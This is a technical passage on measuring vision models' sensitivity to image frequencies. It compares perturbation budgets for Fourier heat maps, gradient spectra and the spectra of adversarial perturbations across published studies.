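For the remaining gratings, the largest pixel change can be a little below A, because the pixels may miss the crests of the wave. At N/4 cycles along one axis, with the phase of π/4 that heat maps use, every pixel changes by 71 percent of A. This is the lowest possible percentage, because the largest change is never smaller than the root-mean-square change, which is v/N. The ℓ∞ norm of a grating therefore lies between v/N and √2·v/N. Contrast, the amplitude divided by the mean brightness, is also proportional to A. For single gratings on images of one size, equal ℓ2 norm, equal ℓ∞ norm and equal contrast are almost the same budget, so the choice between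 them cannot explain a large difference in sensitivity between two frequencies.

Image size matters much more. A norm of 4 corresponds to an amplitude of 0.18 on a 32×32 image but 0.025 on a 224×224 one. The table puts published settings on one scale, without correcting for missed crests.

| Images and setting | ℓ2 norm per channel | Amplitude | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit of 10/255 | 0.89 | 0.039 | 10 |
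| CIFAR-10, norm 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, norm 4 | 4 | 0.18 | 45 |
| ImageNet, limit of 10/255 | 6.2 | 0.039 | 10 |
| ImageNet, limit of 20/255 | 12.4 | 0.078 | 20 |
| ImageNet, norm 15.7 | 15.7 | 0.10 | 25 |
| ImageNet, norm 24 | 24 | 0.15 | 39 |
| ImageNet, norm 40 | 40 | 0.25 | 64 |

The rows with a limit use Tsuzuku and Sato's settings. Soklaski and colleagues' weakest perturbation had norm 1, and Yin and colleagues used the other four norms. Against a mid-grey background, norm 15.7 on ImageNet gives a contrast of 20 percent, and norm 4 on CIFAR-10 gives a contrast of 35 percent.

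These norms apply to each colour channel separately. Over all three channels they are √3 times as large, so Yin and colleagues' norm of 4 becomes 6.9. Limits on adversarial perturbations usually apply to all three channels together. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) trained some CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations of norm 1. If that limit also applies to all three channels together, it corresponds to 0.58 per channel, about a seventh of the norm in Yin and colleagues' map.

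### Perturbations with several frequencies

Two perturbations with the same ℓ∞ norm can have quite different ℓ2 norms if either contains more than one frequency. In Gaussian white noise on a 224-pixel image, the largest pixel change is typically a little over four times the root-mean-square change, compared with at most 1.41 times for a grating. Holding both to the same ℓ∞ limit would therefore give the noise about a third of the grating's ℓ2 norm and a tenth of its energy.

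In Tsuzuku and Sato's experiments, the choice of norm probably decides which of two patterns looks more harmful. They tested a smooth grating and its sign, which gives hard-edged stripes that change every pixel by the full limit. Under the same ℓ∞ limit, the stripes have √2 times the ℓ2 norm of the smooth grating. About 81 percent of the stripes' energy stays at the grating's frequency, and the rest goes to odd multiples of it. The table gives fool ratios on ImageNet. The last column estimates the ratio for a smooth grating with the same ℓ2 norm as the stripes, by linear interpolation between their results at 10/255 and 20/255.

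| Network | Smooth, 10/255 | Hard-edged, 10/255 | Smooth, same ℓ2 norm as hard-edged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 34.6% | 44.1% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 | 38.7% | 40.1% | 51% |
| VGG16 | 49.7% | 53.3% | 61% |
| DenseNet | 36.8% | 39.5% | 48% |

The hard-edged stripes changed more predictions than the smooth grating in every network at equal ℓ∞ norm, but the smooth grating would probably change more at equal ℓ2 norm. The GoogLeNet estimate is too close to show which pattern would change more. For the other three networks, the smooth grating would lose its advantage only if the true curve fell well below a straight line.

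Optimised perturbations raise the same difficulty, because the optimisation determines the mixture of frequencies within the limit. *Same Answer, Different Representations* confined such perturbations to a low or a high band, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 400 test samples. The share of successful attacks and the share of changed answers each differed by at most about three percentage points between the bands. An ℓ∞ limit does not fix the energy, so the perturbations in one band may have had a larger ℓ2 norm. One of the two measures was also near 95 percent for both bands, which left little room for a difference.

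### Four budgets

The threshold T(f) is the smallest norm at which a grating of frequency f raises a model's error to a set level, such as 50 percent. A low threshold means high sensitivity. If a budget allows norm b(f) at frequency f, the threshold in units of that budget is T(f)/b(f).

Giving every grating the same norm makes b(f) constant. The test then shows which stripes do the most damage for a given amount of pixel change. It doesn't depend on a collection of photographs or a human viewer, so it works equally for snapshots, X-rays and satellite pictures. Equal norms also suit some real disturbances. Sensor noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has, on average, equal energy in every coefficient, and an attacker with an ℓ2 limit can put all of it into any one frequency. A network that fails on fine stripes has a real weakness even if photographs rarely contain them.

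Giving perturbations equal norms can make a classifier look biased towards high frequencies when it relies on all frequencies equally. For example, suppose the averages of two classes of image differ, at every frequency, by the same number of standard deviations, so that each coefficient is equally informative. With a 1/f spectrum, the standard deviation σ(f) falls as 1/f, and so does the difference between the classes. If the coefficients are independent and normally distributed, the best linear classifier weights each one by the class difference divided by the variance. That weight is proportional to σ/σ² = 1/σ, and so to f. A grating of 64 cycles would then move the classifier's score 32 times as far as a grating of 2 cycles with the same norm. Neural networks are not linear, but they may show a similar effect because they also learn from images in which fine detail is faint.

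Making the grating's size proportional to the natural-image amplitude removes this effect, and the linear classifier would respond equally at every frequency. This budget measures how large a change must be, relative to what images normally contain at that frequency, before the model fails. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) expresses the comparison as a signal-to-noise ratio at each radial frequency, computed from the energy of the image and of the perturbation on a circle around the centre of the spectrum. Both energies come from the same circle, so the larger number of coefficients at high frequencies cancels out. Relative changes also occur in practice. For example, reducing an image's contrast by 10 percent shrinks every coefficient except the average brightness by 10 percent.

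Some defences against adversarial perturbations rest on similar reasoning. In purification, a defender adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model, hoping to remove any adversarial perturbation along with the noise. *MANI-Pure* (2025) argues that uniform noise damages coarse content when strong and leaves high-frequency perturbations in place when weak, so it varies the noise with frequency. On a 1/f image, however, uniform noise is weakest relative to the coarse content. Noise strong enough to damage that content has already obscured the fine detail, so lost detail may explain much of the drop in accuracy on clean images.

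A budget proportional to image amplitude may be too small to use at high frequencies. If it allows a grating an amplitude of 0.10 at 2 cycles per image, it allows only 0.0018 at 112 cycles. That is less than half of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, so saving the image could erase the grating from an evenly coloured area. Such a budget also does not limit changes in phase. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) perturbed the power of CIFAR-10 images but kept their phases, on the grounds that the phases carry the meaning. An added grating half as large as the image's own component can shift that component's phase by up to 30 degrees, so two changes of similar relative size can have quite different effects.

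An equal-norm-per-octave budget applies to bands of noise and is used to find the scale at which a given amount of disturbance does the most damage. The top octave of a 224-pixel image has 64 times as many coefficients as the 7–14 octave, so each of its coefficients gets an eighth as much norm. The amplitude of a 1/f image also falls by a factor of eight between those octaves. On an average photograph, this budget therefore matches the one proportional to image amplitude when we compare whole octaves. The two differ only on images with steeper or shallower spectra. White noise split into octaves follows the equal-norm-per-grating rule instead.

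The argument for octaves is that neither brain cells nor small convolution kernels respond to one coefficient in isolation, so perturbing whole bands better matches what they can distinguish. Researchers also pool results by octave. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), which studies networks trained with guidance from brain data, sorts their reliance on spatial frequency into octave bands and tests whether changes in any band predict gains in robustness.

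The number of coefficients matters even in tests that don't use octaves. Yin and colleagues scaled their band noise on CIFAR-10 to norm 8, regardless of the width of the square it filled in the spectrum. In a square three cells wide, the noise has a root-mean-square norm of 2.7 per cell, while noise spread over the whole spectrum has 0.25. Widening the square therefore adds higher frequencies and also weakens the noise at the original ones. Comparing low-frequency and high-frequency squares of the same width avoids this problem.

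Comparing perturbations with whole octaves of the image also gives a good argument for using an equal norm at every frequency. Consider an ideal 1/f image of 224 pixels whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each full octave of this image has a norm of about 16, so one of Yin and colleagues' ImageNet gratings, with a norm of 15.7, has about as much energy as any whole octave of the image. Compared with the image's own component at the same frequency, the grating is about 3 times as large at 2 cycles, 10 times at 7 cycles and 80 times at 56 cycles. If a network's filters each pass about an octave, the grating should be compared with the whole octave, and equal norms already give equal relative sizes. If the network can isolate a single frequency, the grating should be compared with that one component, and equal norms make high-frequency gratings relatively much larger. Tsuzuku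 and Sato's single layers with 3-by-3 kernels could not separate similar frequencies, which supports the octave comparison for early layers. Deeper layers combine many such kernels and may be more selective.

Equal visibility sets b(f) to the smallest norm that a person can notice. It shows which frequencies do the most damage before anyone would see a change, which matters when judging concealed attacks or compression that should look lossless. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) ties the size of a perturbation to a table of just-noticeable differences. The table covers the 64 patterns of an 8-by-8 discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform and is also used in JPEG compression. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses a similar table and contrasts it with earlier frequency-based attacks that had one uniform limit. Those attacks worked well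 at low frequencies but visibly degraded the pictures.

Visibility depends on viewing distance and picture content, so this budget needs more assumptions than the others. The frequency bands in such studies also need converting to cycles per image. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* adds the horizontal and vertical indices of each pattern, each from 0 to 7, and calls a sum of 0 to 3 low, 4 to 10 middle and 11 to 14 high. On a 224-pixel image, each index step is 14 cycles per image, so "low" reaches 42 cycles and a vertical grating of 98 cycles still counts as "middle".

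A change that people cannot see can still give an image an unnatural spectrum. *BlurGuard* (2025) examined perturbations that photographers can add to their pictures to stop AI systems from editing them. The perturbations were imperceptible and stayed within an ℓ∞ limit, but they often pushed the picture's power spectrum well away from the 1/f² fall-off of natural images. Making perturbations equally visible is therefore a separate requirement from making them proportional to the natural spectrum.

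### A reversal with invented thresholds

Suppose a model's error reaches 50 percent at norm 8 for a grating of 2 cycles per image, and at norm 2 for a grating of 64 cycles. Under an equal-norm budget, the model is four times as sensitive to the high frequency.

Each threshold can also be divided by the amplitude of a 1/f image at that frequency. If the amplitude is set to 1 at 2 cycles, it is 1/32 at 64 cycles. The thresholds become 8/1 = 8 and 2/(1/32) = 64, so the same model is eight times more tolerant of the high frequency. A visibility budget could have the opposite effect. If people needed twice the norm to notice the finer grating, the thresholds would be 8 and 1, and the model would be eight times more sensitive at 64 cycles.

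The reversal occurs whenever image amplitude falls faster than f to the power −0.4, because the thresholds differ by a factor of 4 and the frequencies by a factor of 32. An exact 1/f spectrum isn't required. With the slope that Ruderman measured in a New Jersey wood, the model would be 5.8 times more tolerant at 64 cycles, and with the slope he gives for beaches, 13 times. If thresholds fall as f to the power −p and image amplitude as f to the power −q, the relative threshold varies as f to the power q − p. Any model with p between 0 and q therefore looks more sensitive to high frequencies when the budget is absolute, and to low frequencies when it is relative to image amplitude.

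### What a change of budget can and cannot alter

Two models are safer to compare than two frequencies. If model A has threshold T_A(f) and model B has threshold T_B(f), any budget divides both by the same positive number, so

$$\frac{T_A(f)/b(f)}{T_B(f)/b(f)}=\frac{T_A(f)}{T_B(f)}$$

At any one frequency, the ratio of the two models' thresholds is the same under every budget, and so is their order. The proof assumes that both models receive the same b(f), so it doesn't cover models tested at different image sizes with the same nominal norm.

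The frequency at which a model has its lowest threshold can change, because b(f) varies with frequency. The ranking of models by average threshold can also change, but only if their curves cross. If model A has the lower threshold at every frequency, it also has the lower average under any positive weights. If A is lower by d₁ at one frequency and model B is lower by d₂ at another, A has the lower weighted average over the two only if w₁d₁ > w₂d₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on those frequencies. The next table adds a second invented model to the example above and uses the 1/f budget for the relative thresholds.

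| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 2 cycles, in norm | 8 | 6 |
| Threshold at 64 cycles, in norm | 2 | 3 |
| Average threshold, in norm | 5 | 4.5 |
| Relative threshold at 2 cycles | 8 | 6 |
| Relative threshold at 64 cycles | 64 | 96 |
| Average relative threshold | 36 | 51 |

Under both budgets, model A is more robust at 2 cycles and model B is more robust at 64 cycles. But A has the higher average threshold when thresholds are measured in norm, and B has the higher average when they are measured relative to the image. Averaging the logarithms of the thresholds avoids this reversal, because measuring relative to the image then subtracts the same constant, the average of log b(f), from both models' averages. B's geometric mean is 1.06 times A's under either budget. The result still depends on which frequencies are included and how they are weighted.

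The guarantee for a single frequency applies to thresholds, but most heat maps record error at one fixed strength. If the models' error curves cross as the grating gets stronger, A will have the lower error at some strengths and B at others, so changing the budget, which changes the strength, can reverse their ranking. Thresholds at 30 percent and 60 percent error can also rank the models differently if the curves cross between those two levels.

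Such crossings occur in practice because models differ in clean accuracy. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a penalty on sensitivity to chosen frequency bands. The "low" network in the table became insensitive to medium and high frequencies, the "medium" network became insensitive to low and high ones, and the "all" network came to respond evenly across the spectrum. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged over all gratings, with 1,024 test images per grating.

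| Network | Clean images | Gratings of norm 3 | Gratings of norm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 40.8% | 31.5% |
| Low | 87.1% | 52.4% | 47.5% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 62.4% | 54.3% |
| All | 87.9% | 60.8% | 48.7% |

The standard network is 7.8 points more accurate than the low network on clean images, but 11.6 points less accurate at norm 3, averaged over frequencies. A perturbation of norm zero leaves the image clean, so the standard network starts ahead at every frequency. At norm 3 it must be behind at one or more frequencies, because its average is lower. The ranking therefore reverses at those frequencies as the norm grows, and a map drawn at a very small norm would show the standard network ahead there.

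Subtracting the clean error can also change how the networks rank. At norm 3, the medium network is more accurate than the all network, but its accuracy has fallen 28.2 points from its clean level, compared with 27.1 for the all network. Testing at many strengths gives a fuller picture. For adversarial perturbations, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* summarises robustness as the area under each model's accuracy curve over a range of perturbation sizes. The area still depends on the range, because clean accuracy has more influence when most of the perturbations are small.

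### Averaging over a heat map

Counting every cell of a heat map equally is a choice, much like setting a budget, and it weights the average towards fine gratings. On a 224-pixel map, about 80 percent of the weight goes to frequencies above 56 cycles per image.

| Frequency (cycles per image) | Share of the average |
|---|---|
| Below 7 | 0.3% |
| 7–14 | 0.9% |
| 14–28 | 3.7% |
| 28–56 | 14.7% |
| 56–112 | 58.9% |
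| Above 112, in the corners | 21.5% |

If a model's error rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on every grating below 14 cycles, its average error over the map would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Yet those frequencies hold nearly 60 percent of the energy in an ideal 1/f image, excluding average brightness. Weighting all gratings equally is reasonable for estimating the damage from a grating drawn at random from the map, but the resulting average is a poor summary of how a model handles coarse, medium and fine structure.

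Krishnamachari and colleagues' averages show how much the weighting could matter. They divide the spectrum of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image at about 5.3 and 10.7 cycles per image, so a plain average over the map gives about 9 percent of the weight to the low band, 26 percent to the medium band and 65 percent to the high band. The low network learned to ignore the medium and high bands, so 91 percent of the weight falls where its training should help. Their separate heat maps show that the low network is most sensitive to low-frequency gratings, while the standard network makes most errors at medium and high frequencies.

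If each of the four octaves from 1 to 16 cycles counted equally, the low band would get about 60 percent of the weight. The low network's lead over the standard one at norm 3 could then shrink or disappear. The averages alone are not enough to check this, but it could be checked by averaging the full heat maps within each octave and then across octaves. The weighting does not determine the whole ranking, because the medium network beats the low one by 10 points at norm 3 even though a smaller share of the weight in its average, about 74 percent, falls in bands it learned to ignore.

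### Budgets matched to each image

A 1/f budget uses the spectrum of an average photograph, but the spectra of individual photographs vary widely. In the outdoor database that Reinhard and colleagues measured, the amplitude of the top octave relative to the 7–14 octave is about 2.4 times as high in an image whose spectrum is one standard deviation shallower than average as in one whose spectrum is one standard deviation steeper. A budget matched to each image would allow correspondingly stronger fine gratings on the one with the shallower spectrum.

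Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University used such a budget for optimised perturbations in Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), a method they published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to the university's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from a network's gradients and then shapes its whole spectrum to follow that of the input picture. Earlier frequency-aware methods applied a fixed mask to every picture. IFAP measures how easily a network errs when the perturbation may be strong only at frequencies where the picture has strong content.

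Yoshida and Okuda tested it on house numbers, general objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. According to the university, the altered pictures resembled the originals more closely than those from existing methods, and the perturbations still fooled a range of networks. They also survived JPEG compression and blurring better. Part of their resistance to blurring probably follows from the budget alone, because blurring removes mainly fine detail, where a perturbation with a 1/f spectrum has far less of its energy than white noise does. A comparison of vulnerability at different frequencies would also need to report the ℓ2 norm that remains after shaping.

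To check the match, Yoshida and Okuda introduced a score called Frequency Cosine Similarity, which compares the shape of the perturbation's spectral profile with the picture's. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so a perturbation ten times as strong gets the same score. It can also be insensitive to high frequencies. For example, we could compute it from the raw amplitudes of a one-dimensional 1/f profile running from 1 to 112 cycles. A perturbation that matched the picture up to 4 cycles and contained nothing above that would still score 0.93 out of 1. Comparing log amplitudes, or scoring each octave separately, would show that the high frequencies are missing.

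Matching the budget to each image can also change which of two models has the higher average threshold at a single frequency. In another invented example, model A's thresholds for a grating are 1 and 6 on two images, and model B's are 2 and 4. A has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If the second image has four times the first one's amplitude at that frequency, the relative thresholds are 1 and 1.5 for A, and 2 and 1 for B. B now has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.25, even though the models' order on each image is unchanged. Geometric means again avoid the reversal, because B's is 1.15 times A's under both budgets.

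## The frequency content of gradients and adversarial perturbations

The gradient of a model's loss gives a sensitivity for every frequency after one forward and one backward pass, whereas a Fourier heat map needs a separate test for every grating. Training reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient with respect to the image has one value for each pixel and colour channel, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that pixel value increased slightly.

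Attackers who know a network's weights usually follow this gradient to build an adversarial perturbation, so the two tend to contain the same frequencies. Researchers have described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency, as evenly spread across frequencies, and as neither high- nor low-frequency. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they summarised the spectra.

### The Fourier transform of the gradient

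Krishnamachari and colleagues compute a measure they call Fourier sensitivity.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for one labelled image and average it over the three colour channels.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves total energy, and square the size of each coefficient to get its power.
3. Round each coefficient's spatial frequency to the nearest whole number k, and add up the power of all coefficients with the same k. These coefficients form a ring around zero frequency.
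4. Divide each ring's total by the power of the whole spectrum, leaving out the coefficient at (0, 0).
5. Average the resulting curves over many images. Krishnamachari and colleagues used 1,000 validation images from each dataset.

The Fourier transform of the gradient is also the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, so there is no need to perturb the coefficients one by one. If A is the inverse Fourier transform, an image x equals A times its coefficients. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the adjoint of A (its conjugate transpose) applied to the gradient with respect to x. The inverse of A is the Fourier transform, and the adjoint equals it exactly when A is unitary, meaning that A preserves energy.

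The link to heat maps follows from a first-order approximation. For one colour channel, let g be the gradient and G its transform, and let U be a grating of frequency (i, j) with unit norm and phase φ. Adding the grating with norm v and random sign r changes the loss L by

$$L(x+rvU)-L(x)\approx rv\,\langle g,U\rangle = rv\sqrt{2}\,|G(i,j)|\cos(\alpha+\varphi)$$

where α is the angle of the complex number G(i, j). For a small grating, the change in loss is therefore v times the gradient's component along that grating. The random sign makes the average change zero, because the loss rises for one sign and falls equally for the other. Averaged over all phases, the squared change is v²|G(i, j)|², so the gradient's power gives the typical size of the response to a faint grating.

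Heat maps usually choose a random sign for each of the three colour channels independently, and the mean squared change is then v² times the sum of the three channels' powers. Krishnamachari and colleagues instead average the gradients across channels before computing the power. If brighter red raises the loss as much as brighter green lowers it, the two gradients cancel, and the network can appear insensitive to red-green stripes that easily disturb it. Adding the channels' powers would match a heat map better.

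The approximation gets worse as v grows. The next term in the expansion depends on the curvature of the loss along the grating. This term grows as v², and the random sign doesn't cancel it. Norm 4 is a large change to a CIFAR-10 image, and the slope at the original image may have little to do with the loss that far away. Also, a heat map records errors instead of loss. The error rate changes only when another class overtakes the correct one, and it levels off near the rate for guessing.

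Fourier sensitivity also measures only shares of the gradient's power, while a heat map measures actual damage. Suppose a network's gradient has 20 units of power at low frequencies and 80 at high ones, and a different training method reduces these to 8 and 2. The low-frequency share rises from 20 to 80 percent, although the network has become less sensitive to both. A shift in the curve towards low frequencies is therefore not evidence that coarse patterns now do more harm.

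Despite these differences, the two kinds of test broadly agreed when Krishnamachari and colleagues ran both. At norm 4, a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network made most errors on gratings of medium to high frequency, and a network trained on the house numbers of SVHN made most errors on gratings of low to medium frequency. The gradient curve was highest at high frequencies for the CIFAR-10 network and at low frequencies for the SVHN network.

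### Differences between datasets, training methods and architectures

Standard-trained ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, most of all to those in the middle of the spectrum. CIFAR-100 networks resembled CIFAR-10 networks, with most of the gradient's power at high frequencies. Within each dataset, the curves were consistent from image to image.

Adversarial training moved the gradient towards low frequencies on every dataset and architecture that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested. Adding Gaussian noise during training and training on Stylized-ImageNet both had a similar but slight effect. Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with altered textures, meant to make networks rely on shape. CIFAR-10 networks trained on severely blurred, noisy, pixelated or JPEG-compressed images were also more sensitive to low frequencies than a network trained on clean images.

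The linear classifier used earlier to compare budgets shows why noise could have this effect. Its weights, the class difference divided by the variance, rise with f on 1/f images. Training noise adds the same variance λ to every coefficient. With the image's own variance set to 1/f², the weight becomes proportional to

$$\frac{1/f}{1/f^2+\lambda}=\frac{f}{1+\lambda f^2}$$

The weight rises with frequency until f = 1/√λ, where the noise is as strong as the image's variation, and then falls. More noise moves the peak to lower frequencies. For a linear classifier the gradient is proportional to these weights, so either fine or coarse patterns can dominate it, depending on the noise in the training images.

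Most popular convolutional networks for ImageNet had similar curves. Inception-v3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, and a Vision Transformer (ViT) was sensitive to middle and high ones. ResNet-18 and two other models were sensitive across the spectrum, though less so at the highest frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues attribute these differences to architecture, but the pretrained networks they downloaded may also differ in training data and settings.

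### Adding or averaging the power around a ring

A ring at 14 cycles per image has about twice as many coefficients as an equally wide ring at 7 cycles. If every coefficient of a gradient has the same power, the total power in a ring rises in proportion to frequency, while the average power per coefficient stays flat. The table shows how three spectra change each time the frequency doubles.

| Power of each coefficient | Average over a ring | Total over a ring of fixed width | Total over an octave |
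|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | unchanged | doubles | quadruples |
| Falls as 1/f | halves | unchanged | doubles |
| Falls as 1/f² | falls to a quarter | halves | unchanged |

Krishnamachari and colleagues use ring totals, so on CIFAR-10 a flat gradient spectrum would put about 65 percent of its power in their high band and only 9 percent in their low one. Their curve for such a network would rise to a peak near 16 cycles and then drop, because only the corners of the square spectrum lie beyond that. Their high-frequency peak on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a gradient with no preference for any frequency. Conversely, the "all" network from their regularised training has equal ring totals but is more sensitive to a single coarse grating than to a single fine one, because the power of its individual coefficients must fall roughly as 1/f.

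The ring average is the ring total divided by the number of coefficients in the ring. That number grows with frequency (up to the corners), so the average can never peak at a higher frequency than the total. The low-frequency peaks that Krishnamachari and colleagues found for SVHN and for adversarially trained networks would therefore stay low with averages. The middle-frequency peak for ImageNet could stay in place or move lower. Comparisons between two networks on images of the same size also hold, since each ring has the same number of coefficients for both.

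The average power in a ring gives the typical effect of one faint grating, while the total limits what an attacker can do with a mixture of gratings. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a small perturbation of norm v within a band can raise the loss by at most v times the square root of the band's total power. With a flat spectrum on CIFAR-10, each grating does equal harm, but an attacker restricted to the high band could raise the loss about 2.7 times as much as one restricted to the low band at the same norm, because the high band has more gratings to combine.

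### The belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

Most of the studies below use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts at or near the original image, computes the gradient, takes a small step that raises the loss, and moves the result back inside the norm limit if it went outside. The attacker usually takes between 7 and 20 such steps. The perturbation is the difference between the final image and the original. To get its spectrum, researchers transform it into frequency coefficients and average their sizes over many images.

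*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) traces the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency to two sources. People cannot see the perturbations, which suggested that they must be fine patterns, and early defences that blurred images or applied JPEG compression seemed to work. Most of that evidence came from CIFAR-10, and the defences worked less well on larger images. The belief still influences the design of defences such as *MANI-Pure* (2025).

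Yin and colleagues tested the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency on a standard-trained and an adversarially trained network. In the text, they describe the standard network's perturbations as more concentrated at high frequencies "relative to the statistics of natural images", but in a figure caption they call the same perturbations uniformly distributed across frequencies. Both descriptions fit a flat spectrum, which has a larger share of its energy at high frequencies than a photograph's spectrum does. "High-frequency" here therefore does not mean that the perturbations' coarse components are weaker than their fine ones.

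The adversarially trained network's perturbations had most of their strength at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. Yin and colleagues averaged only over images on which the attack succeeded. Attacks fail more often against an adversarially trained network, so the two spectra may come from different sets of images, though this seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

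Removing high frequencies is a poor defence even for the standard network. A perturbation's spectrum shows only which frequencies one attack used, and attacks at other frequencies could still succeed. The standard network made many errors on gratings at all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who knows that a filter will remove fine detail can search for a coarser perturbation.

Yin and colleagues warn that studying statistics such as their own spectra is "not a well defined problem", because the result depends on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. They blame this difficulty for many false claims of a method for detecting adversarial images.

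### How the attack shapes the spectrum

Under an ℓ2 limit, the small step that increases the loss most points along the gradient, so it has the gradient's spectrum, apart from overall size. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of ℓ2 PGD perturbations closely matched their networks' Fourier sensitivities, and they present this as evidence that perturbations follow a network's sensitivity. The first step matches by construction, because both spectra come from the gradient. The new finding is that later steps, each taken from an already altered image, keep roughly the same balance of frequencies.

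Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best small step changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Taking the sign adds frequencies that the gradient may not contain. For a gradient that is a pure sinusoid,

$$\operatorname{sign}(\cos\theta)=\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos\theta-\frac{\cos3\theta}{3}+\frac{\cos5\theta}{5}-\cdots\right)$$

The left side has a mean square of 1, and the first term on the right has a mean square of (4/π)²/2 = 8/π², which is the 81 percent already given for hard-edged stripes. Another 9 percent is at three times the original frequency and 3 percent is at five times. When a multiple exceeds the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, aliasing makes it appear at a lower frequency. On a 224-pixel image, for example, the third multiple of a 50-cycle grating appears at 74 cycles.

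Real gradients mix many frequencies, and taking the sign alters their spectrum more. If the gradient's values behave like Gaussian noise, two pixels with correlation ρ in the gradient have correlation (2/π) arcsin ρ after the sign is taken. Since arcsin ρ = ρ + ρ³/6 + ..., a fraction 2/π of the energy, about 64 percent, keeps the gradient's spectrum, and the remaining 36 percent has a broader one. A flat spectrum stays flat, but a gradient concentrated at low frequencies gives a perturbation with noticeably more fine detail. Taking the sign also changes pixels where the gradient is almost zero, such as those in a plain background, by the full amount.

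Maiya and colleagues restrict some attacks to chosen frequencies of the discrete cosine transform (DCT). They note that taking the sign moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies, so their ℓ∞ perturbations are not strictly confined to the chosen frequencies, though their ℓ2 perturbations are. The effect can be large for a DCT pattern that varies both horizontally and vertically, because it is the product of two waves. If each wave keeps 81 percent of its energy at its original frequency, the pattern keeps about 66 percent, so a third of a "single-frequency" attack may lie at other frequencies. However, taking the sign gives every pattern the same ℓ2 norm, so these attacks have equal energy.

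### Evidence that the dataset matters

Maiya and colleagues measured the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation during a PGD attack, and averaged the gradient's DCT over the validation images. They used ResNet-18 networks and limited the perturbation to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from ImageNet. The standard-trained CIFAR-10 network responded most at higher frequencies, and adversarial training shifted its response to lower ones. The networks trained on the other two datasets responded at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which concentrated their response further.

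They conclude that the dataset determines which frequencies adversarial perturbations contain, and that the perturbations are neither high- nor low-frequency in general. The pattern was similar with VGG-16, with an ℓ2 limit, and with shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, so neither the sign step nor the number of pixels seems to explain the difference.

Their maps do not show how strong the preference is, because histogram equalisation spread the displayed values evenly over the colour scale by rank. A spectrum that rises by 5 percent from low to high frequencies would look as steep as one that rises a hundredfold. Their single-frequency attacks give better evidence of a real slope. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against the standard network and low-frequency ones against the adversarially trained network. On the other two datasets, both networks had the same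 overall pattern, and adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies.

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, confined to a given block of DCT frequencies, that changes a network's decision. They call the norm of this perturbation the margin, so a small margin means high sensitivity. Each block contained the same number of frequencies, which avoids the problem with ring totals. Margins on ImageNet and MNIST's handwritten digits were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while margins on CIFAR-10 were nearly uniform.

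To test whether the data or the network caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the DCT coefficients in every image, swapping the coarsest pattern with the finest, and trained new networks on the flipped images. To a person, these images look like noise. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins also flipped, though not exactly. Because the type of architecture and the training algorithm stayed the same, this is stronger evidence of the data's influence than a comparison of two existing datasets that differ in many ways.

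On CIFAR-10, standard training gave almost uniform margins across frequencies for both ordinary and flipped images, so there was little pattern to reverse. But when a DenseNet-121 was adversarially trained against ℓ2 perturbations of norm 1, the perturbations made during training stayed concentrated at low frequencies on ordinary images and at high frequencies on flipped ones. The experiment therefore shows that the data can reverse the spectrum of perturbations against an adversarially trained network, but it doesn't show this for standard-trained networks on CIFAR-10.

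Convolutional networks lose accuracy when the images are flipped. DenseNet-121's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.0 to 91.2 percent with standard training and from 82.9 to 78.3 percent with adversarial training, and its accuracy under attack fell from 54.9 to 42.3 percent. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 fell from 76.2 to 68.1 percent, perhaps partly because Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stopped the training on flipped images early. Flipping preserves all the information in an image, so these drops suggest that the networks learn more easily when that information is arranged in the usual way.

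The descriptions of standard-trained CIFAR-10 networks now look less contradictory.

| Study | What it measured | How it summarised the result | Description for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Perturbation amplitude | Separate value for each frequency | Uniform, or high relative to natural images |
| Krishnamachari and colleagues | Gradient power | Total over each ring | High |
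| Maiya and colleagues | DCT of the gradient | Separate value for each frequency, with equalised colours | High |
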